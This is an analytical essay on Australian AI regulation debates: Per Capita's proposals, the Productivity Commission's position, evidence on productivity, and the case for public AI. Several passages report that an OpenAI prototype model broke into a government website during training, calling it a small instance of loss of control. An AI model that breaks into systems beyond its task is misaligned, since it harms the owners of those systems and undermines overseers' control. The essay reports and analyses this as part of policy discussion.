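Per Capita's most ambitious recommendation was "interpretability", which it defined as the ability of any end user to explain how a system reached its result. But in the same submission it called the way AI reaches its results "currently unknowable", so the rule, taken literally, would stop agencies from using large AI models for these decisions. That may be right for welfare debts, but Per Capita didn't propose a ban. It suggested labels, case studies and diagrams, which could explain what a system is for but not why it rejected someone's claim.

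Robodebt is also an awkward example for a law that keeps its toughest rules for AI, because such a law would not have stopped it. The scheme used simple arithmetic. It spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and treated the result as what they had earned each fortnight.

### The case for existing law

The Productivity Commission made the general case against AI-specific law in its inquiry *Harnessing data and digital technology* (interim report August 2025, final report December 2025). It argued that the law should target harms, whatever tool causes them. A job applicant rejected because of discrimination loses the job whether an algorithm or a manager made the decision. A law that covers only algorithms doesn't address discrimination by managers, and it gives employers a reason to avoid software even where it would be fairer. It also becomes outdated as technology changes.

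The Commission therefore wanted the government to work through these steps:

1. Each regulator reviews how people use AI in its field, and whether this creates more risk of serious harm than there would be without AI.
2. If it does, the regulator checks whether existing law covers the risk, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement. If not, the government amends that law.
3. If amendments can't fix the problem, Parliament considers a new law that applies to any technology.
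4. Parliament passes an AI-specific law only as a last resort, and only for the use in question.

The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, had already done such a review. It found its existing law largely suitable for medical AI, though some points needed more work. The Commission wanted other agencies to finish their reviews urgently, and the government to hold off on mandatory guardrails until then.

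The Commission's main evidence on cost came from the EU's privacy law. Studies it cited found that technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24% relative to the United States, and that only half as many new apps entered the market. The Commission acknowledged that most of this evidence is short-term. A privacy law is also an imperfect guide to an AI law, and these figures leave out any gains in privacy. Separately, Australia imports most of its AI, and there is no international standard to copy. Countries and states with broad AI laws made up about 35% of the OECD's economy.

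The *MRC Submission* (2024) from the Menzies Research Centre, a think tank linked to the Liberal Party, had put the objection more bluntly, comparing the guardrails to a ban on building fast cars because drivers might speed. But Australia regulates how cars are designed as well as how people drive them, and the Productivity Commission itself cited vehicle design rules as a case where technology-specific law makes sense. When a model breaks into a website during training, the problem looks much more like a fault in a car's design than a driver's speeding.

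Waiting for the reviews also has drawbacks. The Commission set no deadline for them and knew of only three agencies that had finished. The government's earlier consultation had already found existing law inadequate for AI, according to ADM+S, a university research centre on automated decisions. Some businesses told the Commission that uncertainty about the guardrails was holding them back, but either passing or dropping the guardrails would have ended that uncertainty.

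Guiao made less of these points than he could have. In his reply, published by Per Capita as *AI is the not silver bullet to a sluggish economy* (2025), he accused the Productivity Commission of echoing technology companies. He argued that AI has negative externalities such as privacy breaches and lost jobs, and that something so complex needs a national AI Act and AI Commissioner. Per Capita's *Submission to the Productivity Commission’s Five pillars of productivity inquiry* (2025) added that the government shouldn't judge AI "through a productivity lens alone". But the Commission agreed that AI causes harm, so Guiao needed to show a harm that amended laws could not address, and his article doesn't give one.

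He did better on copyright. In its interim report, the Productivity Commission had asked whether Australia should let developers mine copyrighted text and data for AI training without permission. Guiao objected that this would sacrifice creative workers to AI's progress. In its final report, the commission called any change to copyright law premature and proposed monitoring licensing deals, creators' incomes and overseas court rulings for three years, then perhaps holding a review.

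The Commission still had a serious argument that a strict rule could drive AI training overseas. It is hard to license millions of ordinary web pages, so developers train their models in countries with looser rules. Australian copyright law generally covers only copying that happens in Australia, so Australian writers could earn nothing from that training unless the government also set conditions for selling AI in Australia. Guiao didn't address this.

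### Extreme risks

In his 2023 submission, Guiao dismissed the most extreme forecasts, from the end of life on Earth to the end of scarcity, as "little more than hype". But he warned against being naive, and regarded military automation and political manipulation as plausible dangers. All his examples involve people using AI to do harm, and he did not discuss AI systems behaving in ways their developers did not intend.

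The Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit that researches AI safety, took that possibility more seriously. Its *Response to the Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) called the Commission's approach "fundamentally flawed". The institute thought ordinary regulation suited some kinds of AI, but that the most advanced systems were different because they can do so many things, their abilities develop unpredictably, and scientists have a poor understanding of how they work. A regulator that waits for evidence of harm may learn too late what a new model can do. The institute proposed a national scientific body to measure these abilities and risks as they develop.

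Guiao accepts much of the premise. He called the largest AI products "black boxes" in 2023, and Per Capita has since stressed that even their makers can't explain their results. If so, it is hard to be confident that the worst forecasts are hype. The June 2026 breach did little damage, but it was a small example of the loss of control that many of those forecasts describe.

Guiao does not appear to have publicly revised his view. The 2024 paper mentioned human-level AI only as a possible future version of the technology, and in September 2025 he expected society to take decades to absorb AI fully. Offices and schools may take that long, but a single model can break into a website well before then.

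### What the government did

The guardrails never became law. Ed Husic, the minister behind them, lost the portfolio to Tim Ayres in May 2025, and the proposal "evaporated", according to IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*. The government did rule out a copyright exemption for AI training that October. In December its National AI Plan largely adopted the Productivity Commission's position, leaving AI harms to existing regulators, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* explains. A new AI Safety Institute would test advanced models and advise those regulators. This was close to the Gradient Institute's proposal but fell well short of creating an AI Commissioner.

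On 15 July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI". In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) made the same comparison as Guiao, asking the audience to imagine that the world had limited social media a decade earlier. But most of the standards concerned data centres, which would have to underwrite new power supply and pay their full share of grid connections. He also promised that the law would stop companies from training AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control, and he expected to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027. In *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*, Matulionyte (2026) noted that the government had still chosen not to introduce mandatory guardrails.

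Later that month, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* added a consultation on privacy reform and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, alongside the digital duty of care.

Then the government learned about the OpenAI breach, which OpenAI reported only in September, three months late, in a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and legal standards for frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. These companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, including one to consider criminal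 penalties for the worst violations. It had not yet specified the fines, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026).

The new regulator would have real power over OpenAI, but the announced standards don't cover the supermarket chain with the faulty hiring tool. Guiao's AI Commissioner would oversee both. In early December 2026, the requests from Guiao and Per Capita stood as follows:

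| Request | Met? | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training data | No | A Senate committee recommended it for copyrighted works |
| AI in the Privacy Act | Partly | Duties to disclose automated decisions start on 10 December 2026, and the government plans further reform |
| Payment for copyright holders | Partly | The government refused an exemption and promised a law, but no payment scheme exists |
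| Oversight of AI bodies that technology companies fund | No | The government's 2026 plans don't mention it |
| Moratorium on the most harmful uses | No | Only narrower measures exist, such as offences for sharing sexual deepfakes |
| AI Act and AI Commissioner | Partly | The government has promised a law and a regulator for frontier companies only |
| Lists of uses by risk, and clarity on products already on sale | No | The government dropped the guardrails they belonged to |
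| Rules for automated government decisions | Partly | The government is developing a framework |

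## Whether AI benefits Australians, and the case for publicly owned AI

The Productivity Commission opposed an AI Act partly because it did not want Australia to lose the economic gains from AI. In the same month as the Commission's interim report, Per Capita's *Checking for MistAIkes, the hidden negative externalities in the AI productivity debate* (2025) questioned how large those gains are. This review of existing studies had four main findings:

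- The productivity benefits are uneven and unclear, and will probably take many years to arrive.
- AI often adds to people's workload or creates new tasks.
- Workers face new problems, including "cognitive decline or debt", extra pressure and worse prospects for the young.
- Lost jobs, unclear liability, and breaches of privacy and copyright remain unresolved. Many of these are negative externalities, costs that fall on people other than those who profit.

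Per Capita complained that many claims of large gains come from short laboratory studies or from companies that sell AI. It therefore looked for studies that examined real-world use, came from independent institutions, and also considered AI's harms. The first two conditions are sensible, but the third biases the result, because a careful study that measured only a benefit would be excluded. Per Capita was open about this, writing that it wanted to offer "counterpoints" to current claims.

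Guiao presented the findings in a September 2025 article, and Per Capita's submission to the Productivity Commission that month relied on them. Per Capita asked the Commission to protect workers and copyright holders, support a central AI regulator, and develop more research. But it wanted the research to supply "compelling counter-claims against perceived AI productivity benefits", which assumes the result in advance.

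### How the studies have held up

Guiao's article said that experienced programmers needed extra time to check and correct AI's work. The evidence is a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

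The researchers warned that later models might speed up the same developers, and they probably did. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Those ten now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers about 4% faster, although both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gains are likely larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

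The first trial also found that people misjudge how much AI helps them, and this result has held up better. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR, 2026). METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Per Capita was right to distrust enthusiastic users, but its best example of AI slowing people down is out of date.

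Guiao also wrote that AI "hardly made a difference" in a large Danish study. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the revised version of that study, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. It linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, it could rule out average effects larger than 2% on either pay or hours, even though many users reported saving time.

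This result still stands, but the records end in December 2024, and pay and hours do not measure output. A teacher who plans lessons in half the time and spends the rest helping students works the same hours for the same salary. 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks. An earlier version of the study estimated the time saved at 2.8% of working hours. Salvaggio (2025) also used that figure to argue against the hype in *Generative AI's Productivity Myth*.

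Guiao could also have cited the Danish study to support his warning about an "AI efficiency trap", in which employers come to expect the extra output that AI is supposed to bring. Danish workers who said they got more done were, on average, no better paid for it. The study gives less support to his fear of a "lost generation" of junior staff. Young people's employment in these occupations fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

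The study behind "cognitive debt" was weak. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brain activity over three sessions. In a fourth session, 18 of them switched between ChatGPT and no help. Participants in the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions and were the worst at quoting their own essays. Guiao said they "over-relied" on AI, but the researchers had told them to use it.

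In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that it needed about 159 participants. They also found that the study reported one result in opposite directions in two places. People who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as those who had no help, so relying on a tool does not always harm recall.

Better evidence supports the underlying worry. Shen and Tamkin (2025) had 52 software engineers learn a new programming library, some of them with AI. Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, that the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner and scored 50% on a later test, against 67% for the others. Engineers who asked the AI for explanations learned much more than those who let it do the work. Tamkin works for the AI company Anthropic, so Per Capita's preference for independent research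 would have excluded this study.

Guiao's article also cites research by Atlassian, an Australian software company. The research appears to be a 2025 survey of about 3,500 developers and managers in six countries. About two-thirds of the developers said AI saved them more than ten hours a week, while half said they lost at least ten hours a week to badly organised work. METR's programmers got these kinds of estimates wrong. Atlassian sells software for organising work, so it benefits if companies believe their work is badly organised.

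Neither Atlassian's survey nor the essay experiment meets Per Capita's own rule, because the survey comes from a technology company and the experiment from a laboratory. Still, the claim that organisation matters is well supported. Imas describes a study of more than 12,000 European firms in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, and by more in firms that spent more on training.

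### The A$116 billion estimate

The Productivity Commission's estimate of the gains is much more optimistic than Per Capita's review, although the Commission calls it conservative. The Productivity Commission worked it out as follows:

1. AI can help with about 20% of tasks, and is worth using for about 70% of those. Multiplying the two gives 14% of economic activity.
2. AI saves 21.5% of the labour in those tasks. In half of the cases it also saves equipment and office space, so the average productivity gain is 16.4%.
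3. Multiplying 14% by 16.4% gives a gain of 2.3% across the economy over a decade. This is multifactor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital.
4. Since higher productivity also encourages investment, output per hour rises by 4.3%. For an economy of A$2.67 trillion, that is about A$116 billion.

The arithmetic shows that the result is an annual amount, about A$4,400 per person, that Australia would reach by the end of the decade, though it is easy to misread as a total for the decade. If multifactor productivity rose by only 0.5%, the low end of the studies the Commission reviewed, the amount would be A$26 billion.

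Per Capita's complaint about laboratory studies applies to part of this calculation. The figure for saved labour comes from two studies and is reduced for harder tasks. One study gave short writing exercises to 444 professionals, so its results are weak evidence about a whole job. The other followed more than 5,000 customer support agents at a real company as it introduced an AI assistant. Both studies used models that are now old, so the estimate could also be too low.

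Most firms had yet to see much benefit from AI by early 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in Australia, the United States, Britain and Germany. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, but on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. This forecast is close to the Productivity Commission's pace. In Australia, the RBA's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025), based on 105 responses from firms, also found that the benefits were still to come.

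The American data are harder to interpret. Annual productivity growth reached 2.8% in figures published in early 2026, and the economist Jason Furman, who had been sceptical, accepted that AI was probably contributing. Growth had averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, but ChatGPT did not exist for the first half of that period, so AI cannot explain all of it. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis still saw no measurable effect on the economy as a whole. One of them suggested that the gains might be real but hidden, because AI lowers the price of whatever it makes abundant.

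Per Capita's claim that the benefits are uneven has therefore held up well. Its prediction that they will take many years to appear is still plausible for the whole economy, but in programming they seem to be arriving much sooner.

A collection of counterpoints can show that a forecast is poorly supported or that people have overlooked a harm, but finding the net effect of AI's benefits and harms requires counting the successes too. One success is a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening with nearly 106,000 women. Imas reports that AI cut scan readings by 44% while screening found 29% more cancers. Per Capita also puts no dollar value on the harms it lists, so nobody can subtract them from A$116 billion or even from A$26 billion.

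The Commission's figure measures output, without subtracting the harm from privacy breaches or the distress of workers who lose their jobs. Guiao is right that governments should consider these harms separately. But Syverson (2026) points out that income per person can't keep growing in the long run without productivity growth, so a government that cares about workers also has reason to want the productivity gains.

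Who receives the gains also matters. The Commission notes that a premium chatbot costs about A$40 a month, while a 1% rise in an average worker's productivity is worth A$150 a month. At those prices, most of the gain stays in Australia, though not necessarily with the worker. The bigger worry about foreign ownership is that the supplier could raise the price or withdraw the service.

### Evidence of dependence

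Guiao wrote about this risk in *A Public, Australian AI*, the 2024 paper for Per Capita that also criticised "Responsible AI". He wanted AI that was sovereign (under Australian control) and public (built for public benefit without a profit motive). A model that a Sydney company trained for profit would be sovereign but not public.

His broadest evidence was a CSIRO report's finding that 73% of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, came from the United States and 15% from China. Those figures don't show who can use the models. Developers publish the weights of some of them, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and an Australian agency can run such a model on its own computers even if the developer later stops publishing the weights. Australia did something similar during Covid, whose shortages Guiao mentions, when it made millions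 of doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine in Melbourne without having invented it.

He also cited the Black Summer bushfires of 2019–20, when satellite images reached Australia with a 24-hour delay that made them "useless" for tracking the fires. This is a good argument for better access to satellites, but not for an Australian language model, which would have received the same delayed images.

The most relevant example of a supplier leaving at a bad time is Microsoft, which pulled out without warning from talks to build a top-secret cloud service for the Department of Defence, disrupting several sensitive projects. But in July 2024, two months after Guiao's paper, the government announced a A$2 billion deal with Amazon for such a service. Having several possible suppliers solved the immediate problem, though it left Australia just as dependent on American companies.

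### Five proposals for public AI

Guiao first wanted technology companies to pay more tax, which could fund public AI. He pointed out that in 2021–22 Microsoft's main Australian company declared only 6.4% of its income as taxable, while Facebook's declared 8.8% and Google's 18.2%. These percentages do not show tax avoidance, because companies pay tax on profit, not revenue. A supermarket can declare a similar share because groceries cost a lot to buy. Microsoft's data centre company had income of A$1.09 billion and no taxable income, but data centres are also very expensive to build.

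To show tax avoidance, Guiao would have needed to look at what the Australian companies paid their overseas affiliates, and whether an unrelated buyer would have paid as much. In 2019, Google agreed to pay the Australian Taxation Office A$481.5 million to settle a dispute over such questions for earlier years.

If governments could not fix the tax system, Guiao wanted a special levy on the largest AI companies. He did not set a rate. By his figures, the main Australian entities of Microsoft, Google and Facebook reported income of about A$9.23 billion in 2021–22. A levy of 3%, for example, would have raised about A$277 million, more than the A$234 million they owed in company tax that year.

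Most of that money would have come from Microsoft, largely from sales of products that had little to do with AI. OpenAI, which was not yet selling ChatGPT, would have paid nothing. A levy today would need a definition of AI revenue that covered OpenAI without also taxing sales of Word. Companies could also pass the cost on, as Google did when it added a fee to advertisers' bills in Britain after the country introduced a digital services tax. Google and Meta already face the News Bargaining Incentive, and the Trump administration has threatened tariffs against countries that tax American technology companies.

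To justify the levy, Guiao quoted a forecast that generative AI could be worth between A$45 billion and A$115 billion to Australia by 2030. He acknowledged that the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, wrote it with Microsoft. A year later, Per Capita warned readers about productivity claims from such sources. Guiao could have made his case without the forecast, because the levy depends on AI being very profitable for the companies, not on the benefits to Australia being that large.

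His next idea was a Public AI Commission, separate from the AI Commissioner he later proposed. It would charge AI companies for using Australian data, including news, creative works and population statistics, and arrange payment for the owners. It would also check that AI was safe. These jobs conflict, because an agency that earns fees when companies use more data has a reason to approve of that use.

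Guiao also wanted the law to make large models and their datasets open to the public, especially to universities and researchers. This conflicts with charging for data. If a novelist licenses a book for AI training and the developer must then publish the dataset, anyone can copy the book from it and the novelist has little left to sell. Guiao saw payment as serving rights holders and open models as serving everyone else, but he did not explain how both could apply to the same book. One solution would be to give approved researchers secure access to the datasets without releasing them, which would also suit his earlier demands for privacy.

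Publishing a model like the OpenAI prototype that broke into a government website would also let other people remove its safeguards altogether, and nobody could recall the copies. Australia would struggle to enforce the rule on a company that could stop selling there. Requiring openness only for models built with public money would avoid most of these problems.

The last proposal, for the public service and charities to build non-profit AI products, is the most practical because it does not require a new foundation model. South Australia's education department, for example, built a chatbot for schools called EdChat on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The department decides how students use it but still depends on the companies for the model. Running such a service on an open model would reduce that dependence at a modest cost, as long as the open model was good enough.

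### What the levy could buy

Switzerland has gone further and trained its own public model. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its weights, training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and excluded websites that had opted out of AI training. The wider research program behind it had a grant of about 20 million Swiss francs over four years and could use Alps, a public supercomputer that cost about 100 million francs. Together these come to less than A$277 million, so one year of the levy could cover a similar effort in Australia, including the computer.

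The levy would raise less than US$200 million, which could not pay for a frontier model. Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. On that trend, a single run in 2026 would cost roughly US$500 million. Australia would also have to pay for failed experiments and start on a replacement model within about a year.

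A public model would therefore be much less capable than the best commercial ones, as Apertus was when it came out. That may not matter for sorting sensitive government records, or for work in Aboriginal languages that large companies have little reason to support. It matters much more for writing software or advising a doctor. If public servants had to use the weaker model for everything, Australia would lose some of the productivity gains the Commission hopes for.

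The United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, argues that Australia should manage its dependence because it cannot become self-sufficient. Switzerland's experience supports this view, because even its public model was trained on chips from Nvidia, an American company that has them made mostly in Taiwan. When Nvidia's chief executive urged every country to own its AI, Guiao remarked that this would presumably help the company sell more of its products.

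But managing dependence on a supplier requires some ability to leave. A welfare agency that could move its work to a public model, even a worse one, would be in a stronger position when its supplier raised prices, and could keep operating if the supplier withdrew, as Microsoft did. This is a good reason to build something on the scale of Apertus and to use it for routine work, because a model that the government kept only for emergencies would probably be out of date when one came.
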